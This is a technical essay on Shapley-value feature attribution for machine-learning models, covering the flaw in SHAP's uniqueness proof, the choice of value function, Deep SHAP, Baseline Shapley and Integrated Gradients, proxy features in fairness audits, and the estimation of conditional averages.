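Missingness does not constrain this case, since the input (1, 1, 1) has no absent features. If an input lacks some features, the method can leave them out of the order and give them a score of zero.

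The fixed-order method satisfies consistency. Each feature's score is its marginal contribution when added to the features ahead of it. Consistency restricts the scores only when all of a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in the second model as in the first. The contribution used as the score is then at least as large too, so the score can't fall.

The fixed-order method therefore has all three properties but isn't the Shapley value. Only symmetry rules it out. $x_1$ and $x_3$ add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither, but one scores 0.0001 and the other 0.99.

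Many other methods also have the three properties. Aaron Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves that any weighted average over the orders has them, as long as the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and stay the same for every model. In the example, putting half the weight on the order 1, 2, 3 and half on 3, 2, 1 gives scores of about 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

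Fisher leaves open whether every method with the three properties is an average of this kind, but some are not. One counterexample starts with the Shapley values and, for every model, adds 10 to the first feature's score and subtracts 10 from the second's whenever both are present. The total doesn't change, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because it compares a feature's score in one model with the same feature's score in another, and the shift of 10 cancels. The example is artificial, but it shows that without symmetry, the three properties don't even guarantee a score of zero for a feature that never changes the worth of any coalition.

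### The missing step and the repair

Lundberg and Lee argue in the paper's supplement that symmetry is redundant. Van Batenburg places the error just before the supplement's equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee swap two features $i$ and $j$. If the two are interchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the worth of any coalition. Consistency, applied in both directions, then guarantees that each feature keeps its old score, but it doesn't follow that the two scores are equal. To show that they are, one must also assume that $i$ takes over $j$'s score when it takes over $j$'s place.

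Fisher identifies this assumption as *anonymity*, which means that the names of the features can't affect the explanation. In game theory anonymity is a stronger condition than symmetry, so the proof assumes more than the symmetry axiom it was supposed to do without. The consistency property as printed has the same feature $i$ on both sides. If it instead compared different features, so that $i$ had to score at least as much as $j$ whenever its contributions were at least as large, symmetry would follow at once, which would also make the proof work.

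Restoring symmetry as a requirement fixes the problem. The product example needs no theorem, because symmetry makes the three scores equal and local accuracy makes them add up to $1-\varepsilon^3$, so each must be a third of that. For the general case, van Batenburg had to be careful about which features symmetry covers, because if it covers absent features, no method can satisfy all the properties at once. Suppose that only the first of two features is present in the input, and that the worths are 0 for neither feature, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. Missingness gives the absent feature a score of zero. Symmetry would then give the present feature zero too, but local accuracy requires it to get 1.

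His version therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input. Together with local accuracy and missingness, these restricted properties leave the Shapley value as the only method. The proof converts each model into a game among the present features, with $v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\emptyset)$, and each game back into a model, and then applies Young's theorem. Games must be converted back into models because Young's argument compares a game with simpler ones, and each simpler game must also correspond to a model.

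The mistake doesn't change any SHAP scores, because the software averages over all orders with equal weights anyway. But it weakens the case against other methods. Contrary to what Lundberg and Lee inferred, a rival method can satisfy both local accuracy and consistency if it violates symmetry. Their counterexample to Saabas's method for decision trees still holds, because it shows directly that the method violates consistency.

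None of the three reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, questioned the omission. Lee's (2022) lecture slides list symmetry among the axioms of the Shapley value, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026 (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), still states the theorem with only local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and refers readers to the 2017 paper for the proof.

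### Whether features should be treated alike

Fisher doubts that symmetry is always wanted, and gives the hypothetical example of screening a health worker for COVID-19. The worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. An analyst would put the risk of infection at 10% with no information and at 98% with all three facts. Given only one fact, the estimate would be 5% for the absence of a cough, 20% for the fever and 96% for the positive swab. With only one fact unknown, it would be 15% if that were the swab result, 93% if it were the fever and 99% if it were the absence of a cough.

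| | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six orders, equal weights | −3.3 | 7.2 | 84.2 |
| Only orders with the swab last | −5 | 10 | 83 |

Both rows add up to 88 percentage points. Clinics rarely take a swab before they check for fever and cough, so the second row arguably better describes what each check contributes in practice. Equal weighting also counts orders in which the swab comes before the fever check, which then adds only 3 to 5 points.

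A company can subtract the cost of recruiting an employee from its profit, and then the order of recruitment is arbitrary. The same subtraction isn't possible when the cost of measuring a feature is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so the order may carry information that the game leaves out. Fisher also cites Frye and colleagues (2019), who argue for choosing the weights to reflect known causes and effects. Fisher thinks equal weights are a reasonable default for someone debugging a model without such knowledge. That seems right, but it makes symmetry a choice that suits some purposes rather than a property that any good explanation must have.

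### One formula, many Shapley values

Even with symmetry restored, the theorem holds only for a given value function, which people can easily overlook when they cite it as a reason to use SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless because there are many possible value functions.

The product of two features, $f(x)=x_1x_2$, shows how much the scores can change at the input (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey calculate the scores for two baselines, and Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function with data in which half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1).

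| How absent features get their values | Base | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From the baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From a randomly drawn case | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each from its own randomly drawn case | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The methods in the last two rows both average over the data. In the third row, an absent pair takes both values from the same case, so the pair is always (0, 0) or (1, 1). In the fourth, which corresponds to the method of Datta, Sen and Zick, the two values come from separate draws, so the pair is (0, 1) or (1, 0) half the time. The total to divide also differs, at 0.5 in the third row and 0.75 in the fourth.

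Each row satisfies the axioms with respect to its own game. The second row doesn't breach symmetry, even though the model treats its two inputs alike, because the two players aren't interchangeable in that game. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so adding it changes nothing.

The axioms constrain how scores relate to the game, though readers are likely to take them as guarantees about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi collect cases in which the axioms hold but such guarantees fail. Let $x_1$ take the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, independently of $x_2$, and compare the models $\sqrt{x_1}+x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$. The second responds more steeply to $x_1$ throughout that range, but at $x_1=2$ the SHAP score of $x_1$ is about 0.03 in the first model and 0 in the second. This doesn't violate consistency, because its condition concerns marginal contributions in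 the game. Here those contributions equal the difference between the $x_1$ term and its average, which is 0 in the second model because $x_1$ averages 2.

That case is easy to defend, since a SHAP score is supposed to measure departure from the average, but another is harder. Suppose the model is $100x_1+x_2$ and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. With the conditional value function, however, the score of $x_2$ is about +16.1 at the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). In these data $x_2=0$ occurs only with $x_1=1$, so $x_2=0$ implies a high output. The score reflects what the value of $x_2$ indicates about $x_1$, and someone who reads it as the effect of $x_2$ inside the model will get the direction wrong. For the same reason, conditional scores can be nonzero for a feature that the model never uses.

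### Deep SHAP and the order of multiplication

Another difficulty, even when everyone agrees on the game, is that Deep SHAP's result depends on how the network divides up the calculation. This happens because Deep SHAP chains together the scores of the network's components.

Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product of three features again, this time with a baseline of zeros. One implementation multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, then the result by $x_3$. Deep SHAP starts at the last step and gives 1/2 each to the intermediate product $x_1x_2$ and to $x_3$. It then goes back one step and splits the intermediate product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An implementation that computes $x_2x_3$ first gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley value for the whole function is 1/3 for each feature.

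Longer chains make the gap wider. If a network multiplies four features one after another, the last gets 1/2 and the first two get 1/8 each. If it multiplies them in two pairs and then multiplies the two products, each feature gets 1/4.

The scores still add up to 1, but symmetry fails in both three-feature implementations. Consistency, which Deep SHAP was meant to bring to DeepLIFT, fails too. Two networks that compute the same function have the same marginal contributions for every feature, so consistency, applied in both directions, requires the same scores. The method's speed may justify some error, but the theorem about exact Shapley values does not support scores that depend on where the brackets are.

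### Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi propose stating the axioms directly for the model $f$, the input $x$ and a baseline $b$. Their method, *Baseline Shapley*, computes Shapley values using the baseline value function. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero, since replacing its value never changes the output.

When features such as income can take a continuous range of values, infinitely many methods satisfy efficiency, linearity (a stronger form of additivity), dummy and symmetry. Two further axioms narrow the choice. *Affine scale invariance* requires that a feature's score not depend on its units or zero point, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Demand monotonicity* requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value with all else fixed doesn't lower its score.

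The second axiom takes its name from economics, where the corresponding problem is to divide the cost of a service among users according to how much each demands. Economists had already shown that only one cost-sharing rule, Shapley–Shubik, satisfies all six axioms. To apply this result to model explanations, Sundararajan and Najmi convert any explanation problem into two cost-sharing problems. They first shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and flip its sign if its value is then negative. Scale invariance guarantees that the scores stay the same. They then add a linear function steep enough to make the model increase in every feature. The sum and the added function are both valid cost functions, and by linearity the original scores are the cost shares for the sum minus those for the added function.

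Their corollary omits efficiency from its list of axioms, but the result depends on it, because a method that halves every Baseline Shapley score would satisfy the other five. The conversion also assumes that the model's slopes are bounded. Decision trees don't meet that condition because their outputs jump, although one can still compute Baseline Shapley for them.

The same strategy yields a matching result for a different method. *Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for neural networks, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each one's effect along the way:

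$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt .$$

The derivative inside the integral is the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$ at a given point on the line. Baseline Shapley switches features from baseline to input one at a time, each in a single jump, and averages the resulting changes in output over all orders. If we instead divide each feature's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values with each step as a separate player, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients score when the model is smooth.

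In their uniqueness result for Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Najmi replace demand monotonicity with *proportionality*. This axiom requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. A few small functions, all with baseline zero, show what each of the two axioms excludes.

| Function and input | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
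|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (5, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (5, 6) | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 0 |

The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides this total in the ratio 5 to 1, so $x_1$ gets 180. Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ 170, the average of the 125 it adds when it goes first and the 215 it adds when it goes second.

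For the minimum function, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever feature is smaller along the line, which is $x_2$ at (5, 1). Raising $x_2$ to 6 makes $x_1$ the smaller feature, so the score of $x_2$ drops from 1 to 0, even though raising $x_2$ can never lower the minimum. This violates demand monotonicity. Under Baseline Shapley, the same change raises the score of $x_2$ from 0.5 to 2.5.

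For the minimum at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, and suggest that $x_1$ acts to increase the minimum while $x_2$ acts to decrease it. Their definition actually gives each feature 0.5. An absent feature takes the baseline value 0, so the minimum stays 0 until both features are present, and whichever arrives second adds 1. The printed scores result from leaving an absent feature out of the comparison. The minimum is then 5 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 1 with both, so $x_1$ contributes 5 or 0 and $x_2$ contributes 1 or −4, depending on the order. This small slip illustrates the paper's main point well, because the same model, input and formula give $x_2$ a positive or a negative score depending on how "absent" is interpreted.

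The choice between the two methods is partly practical. Integrated Gradients needs derivatives, so it doesn't work for ensembles of decision trees. It can also fail where a network has kinks. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 1) with baseline zero, the derivatives don't exist anywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature. But for images with a black baseline, Baseline Shapley evaluates the model on images in which some pixels are black and others have their original values, whereas Integrated Gradients uses dimmer versions of the whole image.

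The uniqueness proofs are open to question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that earlier work by Lundstrom and colleagues criticised the proof for Integrated Gradients, arguing that results about cost sharing don't transfer so easily to machine learning. The proof for Baseline Shapley relies on the same transfer, so the objection bears on it too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients. One set keeps linearity, scale invariance and proportionality, includes efficiency explicitly, and adds that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input.

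They also describe which methods remain under fewer axioms. For smooth (more exactly, analytic) models, the methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and the new non-negativity requirement are exactly the averages over paths from baseline to input along which no feature reverses direction. Integrated Gradients uses the straight path. Baseline Shapley averages over the paths that change one feature at a time, and the fixed-order method from the start of this section uses one of those paths. The fixed-order method, which is the counterexample to Theorem 1, therefore belongs to the same family as the two methods that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, and excluding it requires further axioms.

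### Who chooses the baseline

Even a valid uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley would apply only after someone had picked a baseline. In the repayment example, income scored 45 and the house 15 when the baseline was an applicant with neither a high income nor a house. If the baseline is instead an applicant with a high income but no house, income scores 0 and the house 20. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the prediction with different baselines.

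Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the same values as the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get a score of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could act on. But the axioms equally allow a lender to keep an awkward feature out of the explanation by choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on it.

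Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that people must also select and interpret a baseline, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case they propose averaging the scores over randomly drawn baselines, which gives the marginal version of SHAP. This requires choosing a population to draw from, and the lender's past applicants may differ a good deal from those it approved. They also prove that Baseline Shapley is a limiting case of the conditional definition, for an invented population in which each feature independently has its baseline value almost always and the applicant's value very rarely. The three-feature counterexample uses a population of this kind, with a baseline of (0, 0, 0).

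## A feature the model never uses

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong value function, using an example in which two features carry the same information but the model uses only one. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and half the data points are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). At the input (1, 1) the model returns 1, and its average output is 1/2, so the two features' scores must sum to 1/2. The conditional value function gives each feature 1/4, although the model ignores $x_2$. The marginal value function gives the full 1/2 to $x_1$.

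### The two games in full

The two value functions differ in only one worth.

| Known features | Conditional worth | Marginal worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2=1$ is known, the conditional version averages the model's output over the cases with $x_2=1$. All of them have $x_1=1$, so the average is 1. The marginal version sets $x_2$ to 1 but still draws $x_1$ from all the data, so the average stays at 1/2.

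With two features there are two orders. In the conditional game, whichever feature comes first raises the worth from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+0\right)=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+0\right)=\tfrac14 .$$

In the marginal game, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either position and $x_2$ never adds anything:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(0+0\right)=0 .$$

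The features don't have to match perfectly for this to happen. If each still has a 50% chance of being 1 but they agree in only 90% of cases, knowing $x_2=1$ raises the expected output to 0.9. The conditional scores are then 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The score of $x_2$ is zero only when the two features are independent.

When the two features always agree, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ also has conditional scores of 1/4 and 1/4, so someone who sees only these scores can't tell which feature the model uses.

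### Axioms of the game and axioms of the model

The score of 1/4 for $x_2$ is consistent with the dummy property, which in Shapley's theorem applies to $v$, not $f$. The property gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$ when added to a coalition. In the conditional game, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the worth from 1/2 to 1, so $x_2$ isn't a dummy.

The axioms require this result. The two features are interchangeable in the conditional game, so their scores must be equal by symmetry, and the scores must add up to 1/2 by efficiency.

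Sundararajan and Najmi give the same diagnosis. Each axiom has the form "if the value function has this property, the scores must have that one". The conditional value function $v$ depends on the data as well as on the model $f$, so $v$ can lack a property that $f$ has, and then the axiom doesn't apply. They therefore state the dummy property for the model itself, so that a feature gets zero whenever changing its value never changes the model's output. Marginal scores and their own Baseline Shapley meet this stricter requirement. Conditional scores are guaranteed to meet it only when the features are independent.

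Shapley's theorem holds for both games, so it can't show whether the stricter requirement is right. That depends on what people want to learn from the scores.

### Small tables and sparse data

An unused feature can also get a large score. Sundararajan and Najmi's example has two features, $x$ and $y$, and three possible cases, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny probability.

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Model $y^2$ | Model $x$ | Model $y^2+x$ |
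|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The model $y^2$ outputs 25 at the input (5, 5), and its average output is about 2.5. Only one case has $x=5$, and it is also the only one with $y=5$, so knowing either value is enough to identify the case. Every coalition except the empty one is therefore worth 25. The two features share the difference of 22.5 equally, so they each get 11.25, even though the model never uses $x$.

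Sundararajan and Najmi use the same table to argue that conditional scores aren't linear. If $y$ is the only feature in the explanation of the model $y^2$, it gets 22.5. It gets 0 for the model $x$, where it doesn't appear. If the scores were linear, $y$ would therefore get 22.5 for the combined model $y^2+x$. It gets 13.25, because the difference from the average is 26.5 and the two features split it equally.

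This argument is weaker than it looks because the list of players changes partway through. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from the model $y^2$ and 2 from the model $x$, which add up to 13.25. The scores add up like this for any two models, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The example is still a useful warning about models that combine many decision trees. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for just two small trees. Exact conditional scores can fail this way only if the explanations of the trees and of the whole model use different sets of features.

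Their objection about sparse data is more serious in practice. In the input (5, 5), both values occur nowhere else in the data. When features are continuous measurements, this is true of most values. If it is true of every value in an input, any known feature identifies the case, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference from the average. With $n$ features, each one gets

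$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-v(\emptyset)}{n},$$

whatever the model does with it.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features each. They fitted a linear model with the lasso to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and ignored the other seven. When they took the conditional averages directly from the data, the seven unused features had nonzero scores. After they added a tiny amount of noise, which made every value unique, all ten features had identical scores. For a patient whose prediction is 50 points above the average, each feature would then get 5 points, so the seven unused features would get 35 in total.

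One remedy is to treat values as matching when they are close. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. They found that the scores changed with the tolerance, and they had no clear way to choose one.

A defender of conditional scores can reply that this fault comes from the estimate, not the definition. The calculation treats 442 patients as the entire population. In the whole population, many people share almost any given body mass index, so knowing it doesn't identify a patient. But estimation can't explain the score for $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the distribution is known exactly and the unused feature still gets 1/4.

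### Equal roles, unequal scores

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that features with equal roles in a model can get unequal scores. In their example, the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$, and each feature is independently either 1 or 2. The value 2 has probability $p$ for $x_1$ and $q$ for $x_2$. At the input (2, 2), the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, $x_1$ gets 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.9, although they have the same value and the same role in the model.

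Because the features are independent, the marginal scores equal the conditional ones, so the objection applies to both. Janzing and colleagues reply that this result should be expected, because the scores explain why the output is above average, and $x_2$ is further above its average of 1.1 than $x_1$ is above its average of 1.9. If a feature had its average value, nobody would credit it with moving the output away from the average. Symmetry still holds in the game because the two features aren't interchangeable players, since knowing $x_1$ alone gives a worth of 3.1 and knowing $x_2$ alone gives 3.9.

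The reply is convincing, because Baseline Shapley gives this model the same scores of 0.1 and 0.9 if the baseline is the average input (1.9, 1.1). Sundararajan and Najmi's own symmetry axiom allows the difference, since it requires equal scores only when the two features also have equal baseline values.

### A copied feature

If unused features can get credit, someone has to decide which of them to include in the explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues show that this choice can change the scores of all the other features. They start with two features, $A$ and $B$, and add a third, $C$, an exact copy of $B$.

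Suppose that the worth is 1 when both $A$ and $B$ are known and 0 otherwise. (The product of two features that are rarely 1 comes close to this at the input (1, 1).) Whichever feature comes second adds the whole point, so each gets 1/2. With the copy included, $A$ and either one of $B$ and $C$ are enough. Kumar and colleagues' general formulas then become

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot 1=\tfrac23,\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac16\cdot 1=\tfrac16 .$$

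This is the same game as Shapley's one left glove and two right gloves, with $A$ as the left glove.

The copy adds no information and doesn't change any prediction, but the score of $A$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The combined score of $B$ and its copy falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With nine identical versions of $B$, $A$ would get 9/10 and the nine together would get 1/10.

The effect of adding the copy, $C$, depends on how the features work together. If either $A$ or $B$ is enough on its own, each gets 1/2 without the copy and all three get 1/3 with it, so the combined score of $B$ and $C$ rises to 2/3. If the contributions of $A$ and $B$ add up, $B$ and $C$ share the score $B$ had before, and $A$'s score doesn't change.

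Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a check on discrimination. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. Two auditors examining the same model will report different scores for ethnicity if only one of them includes $C$.

Knowledge of causes can help with the choice. Frye and colleagues' 2019 proposal, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $B$ causes $C$, then $C$ always arrives after $B$ and gets a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues add that $A$ and $B$ keep the scores they had without the copy, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. $B$ comes before $C$ in three orders, and $A$ comes after $B$ in two of those. If the three orders are weighted equally, $A$ gets 2/3 and $B$ gets 1/3.

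### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing and colleagues trace the unused feature's score to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores home ownership, and people with high incomes are more likely to own a house. Learning that an applicant owns a house raises the output one would expect from the model, because the applicant probably has a high income. Changing the home ownership entry from "no" to "yes" doesn't change the income entry, so the output stays the same.

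The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction, the *do-operator*. $E[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ is the average outcome in cases where $X_1$ happens to be $x_1$. $E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]$ is the average outcome if someone sets $X_1$ to that value. When three variables have a common cause and together determine $Y$, the second quantity is

$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\sum_{a,b}P(X_2=a,\,X_3=b)\;E[Y\mid X_1=x_1,\,X_2=a,\,X_3=b].$$

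Here $a$ and $b$ run over the possible values of the other two variables (for continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum). Their probabilities are taken over all cases, not only those with $X_1=x_1$. Setting $X_1$ breaks its connection with the other two variables but leaves their connection with each other intact.

To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an applicant from the inputs to the program. The inputs normally match the real features, but a tester can enter anything. Changing one input doesn't change the others, and together the inputs determine the output. The effect of setting the inputs in a coalition $S$ is therefore

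$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. In the example with two equal features, setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ at its average of 1/2, so the output stays at 1/2 on average and $x_2$ gets zero.

The argument concerns only the causal process inside the program, so it doesn't require any knowledge of causes in the outside world. It makes no difference, for example, whether a high income leads people to buy houses or owning a house raises their income.

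Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that changing the software to estimate conditional averages more accurately makes it worse. They acknowledge that a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick already contained the main ideas in a more general form.

Janzing and colleagues also ran two numerical tests. In one, they generated data for linear models with three or ten features, some of which had a coefficient of zero. In the other, they repeatedly picked four features from a set of smartphone measurements and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. They measured errors against the Linear SHAP formula, which gives the exact marginal scores of a linear model, and marginal scores had smaller errors than conditional scores in both tests.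 These results show how far conditional scores can be from marginal ones, but not which of the two is the better explanation.

The causal argument is sound for questions about what the program does with its inputs, but other questions need a different calculation. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) contrast this argument with the approach of Heskes and colleagues, who want to know how the real features affect the real outcome. A rise in someone's actual income may well lead them to buy a house, so for that purpose the other features can no longer be drawn as if income had not changed. Taufiq and his co-authors, two of whom also wrote the 2019 paper, still regard setting a value as the right way to fix a feature, but they accept a drawback of marginal scores, which can depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur.

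### Proxies and patterns in the data

The strongest argument for crediting an unused feature comes from cases where another feature acts as a proxy for it. American lenders used to refuse loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, a practice known as redlining. A model that takes the neighbourhood as an input but not the applicant's race can have the same effect. Race would have a marginal score of zero in such a model, but its conditional score can be nonzero because knowing an applicant's race changes the expected prediction.

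Kumar and colleagues call this the debate over indirect influence. They cite Adler and colleagues, who count the information that other features carry about a feature as part of that feature's influence, and, on the other side, Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, used health records of 25,535 Americans to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The marginal score of body mass index was zero, but its conditional scores were not, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Including it in the conditional calculation also lowered the other features' scores. The paper suggests that auditors could use conditional scores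 to find models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the idea on census data with a neural network that predicts who earns more than $50,000. They trained the network further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network's predictions matched the old one's in 98.5% of cases, but its average marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. A regulator who looked only at marginal scores could conclude that the penalty had removed the role of sex, although the predictions had hardly changed.

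Frye and colleagues describe conditional scores as measuring a model's dependence on the information in a feature, rather than the feature's place in a formula. Two models that give the same outputs for all inputs that occur in the data have the same conditional scores. This helps someone who cares about outcomes, but it limits what an audit can establish. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, let $x_1$ be the neighbourhood and $x_2$ race. The conditional scores are 1/4 and 1/4 whether the model uses only the neighbourhood or only race, so they don't show how the disparity arises. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite error, in which an auditor wrongly concludes from a nonzero score that the model takes the feature as an input.

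Auditors can find such a disparity without Shapley values by comparing the average prediction for each group, which in this example would be 0 and 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues concede that checking correlations would also reveal proxies.

Conditional scores are also useful to people who care more about the data than about the model. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, the conditional worth of a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given the features in it. The scores then describe how well each feature predicts the outcome, whether or not the model's formula contains that feature. To check this, they predicted whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results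 agreed with the conditional scores of a single model that used all ten.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues show why a scientist might want to credit a feature the model never uses. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A lasso model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, so it can leave out a gene that affects the response. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, which are zero for genes the model left out.

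They also found that marginal scores did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. The advantage of conditional scores in this experiment thus came from spreading credit over correlated genes, which a different model can also do.

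The same paper recommends marginal scores for a bank's customers. The test used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. The researchers replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring features. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because a feature's marginal score in a logistic regression is exactly the change in the log odds when that feature moves to its average.

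By 2020, Lundberg and Lee had moved from defining SHAP with conditional averages to the view that the right version depends on the application. The disagreement continues, but Sarpong and Commey take a similar view in their July 2026 survey. They recommend the marginal version for debugging a model and the conditional version for measuring how well features predict under the observed data.

### Estimating conditional averages

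Estimating conditional scores requires a separate conditional distribution for each coalition, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The model being explained doesn't contain these distributions. The original version of Tree SHAP, for instance, relies on the branches of the trees, which contain no information about features the trees never split on. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ it would therefore return the marginal scores, 1/2 and 0.

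Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept Kernel SHAP's regression and replaced its marginal averages with estimates of conditional ones. The simplest of their methods assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Given the known values $x_S$, the absent features are then also normal, with mean

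$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S).$$

The formula shifts the average of each absent feature according to how far the known values are from their own averages and how strongly the features are correlated. The program draws samples from the resulting distribution, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. A second method relaxes the assumption that the features are normally distributed. It uses a *copula*, which keeps each feature's own distribution and applies the normal model only to the dependence between features.

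Their third method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It compares the input with every case in the data on the known features, and gives a case at distance $D$ the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma$ is very large, all cases count equally and the result is the marginal average. If $\sigma$ is very small and the input is itself in the data, only the input counts, which gives the equal scores that Sundararajan and Najmi found. The method works best with few known features, since close matches on many features are rare. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried a combination that switched to the normal or copula method when more than three features were known.

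In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods beat the original Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the true conditional scores and Janzing and colleagues against the marginal ones, so each group tested against the definition it prefers.

Later methods estimate the conditional average $v(S)$ by regression. Of all predictions of the model's output from the features in $S$, $v(S)$ has the smallest mean squared error, so a regression that predicts $f(x)$ from $x_S$ estimates it directly. One can fit a separate regression for each coalition, or train a single one that also takes a list of the known features as input.

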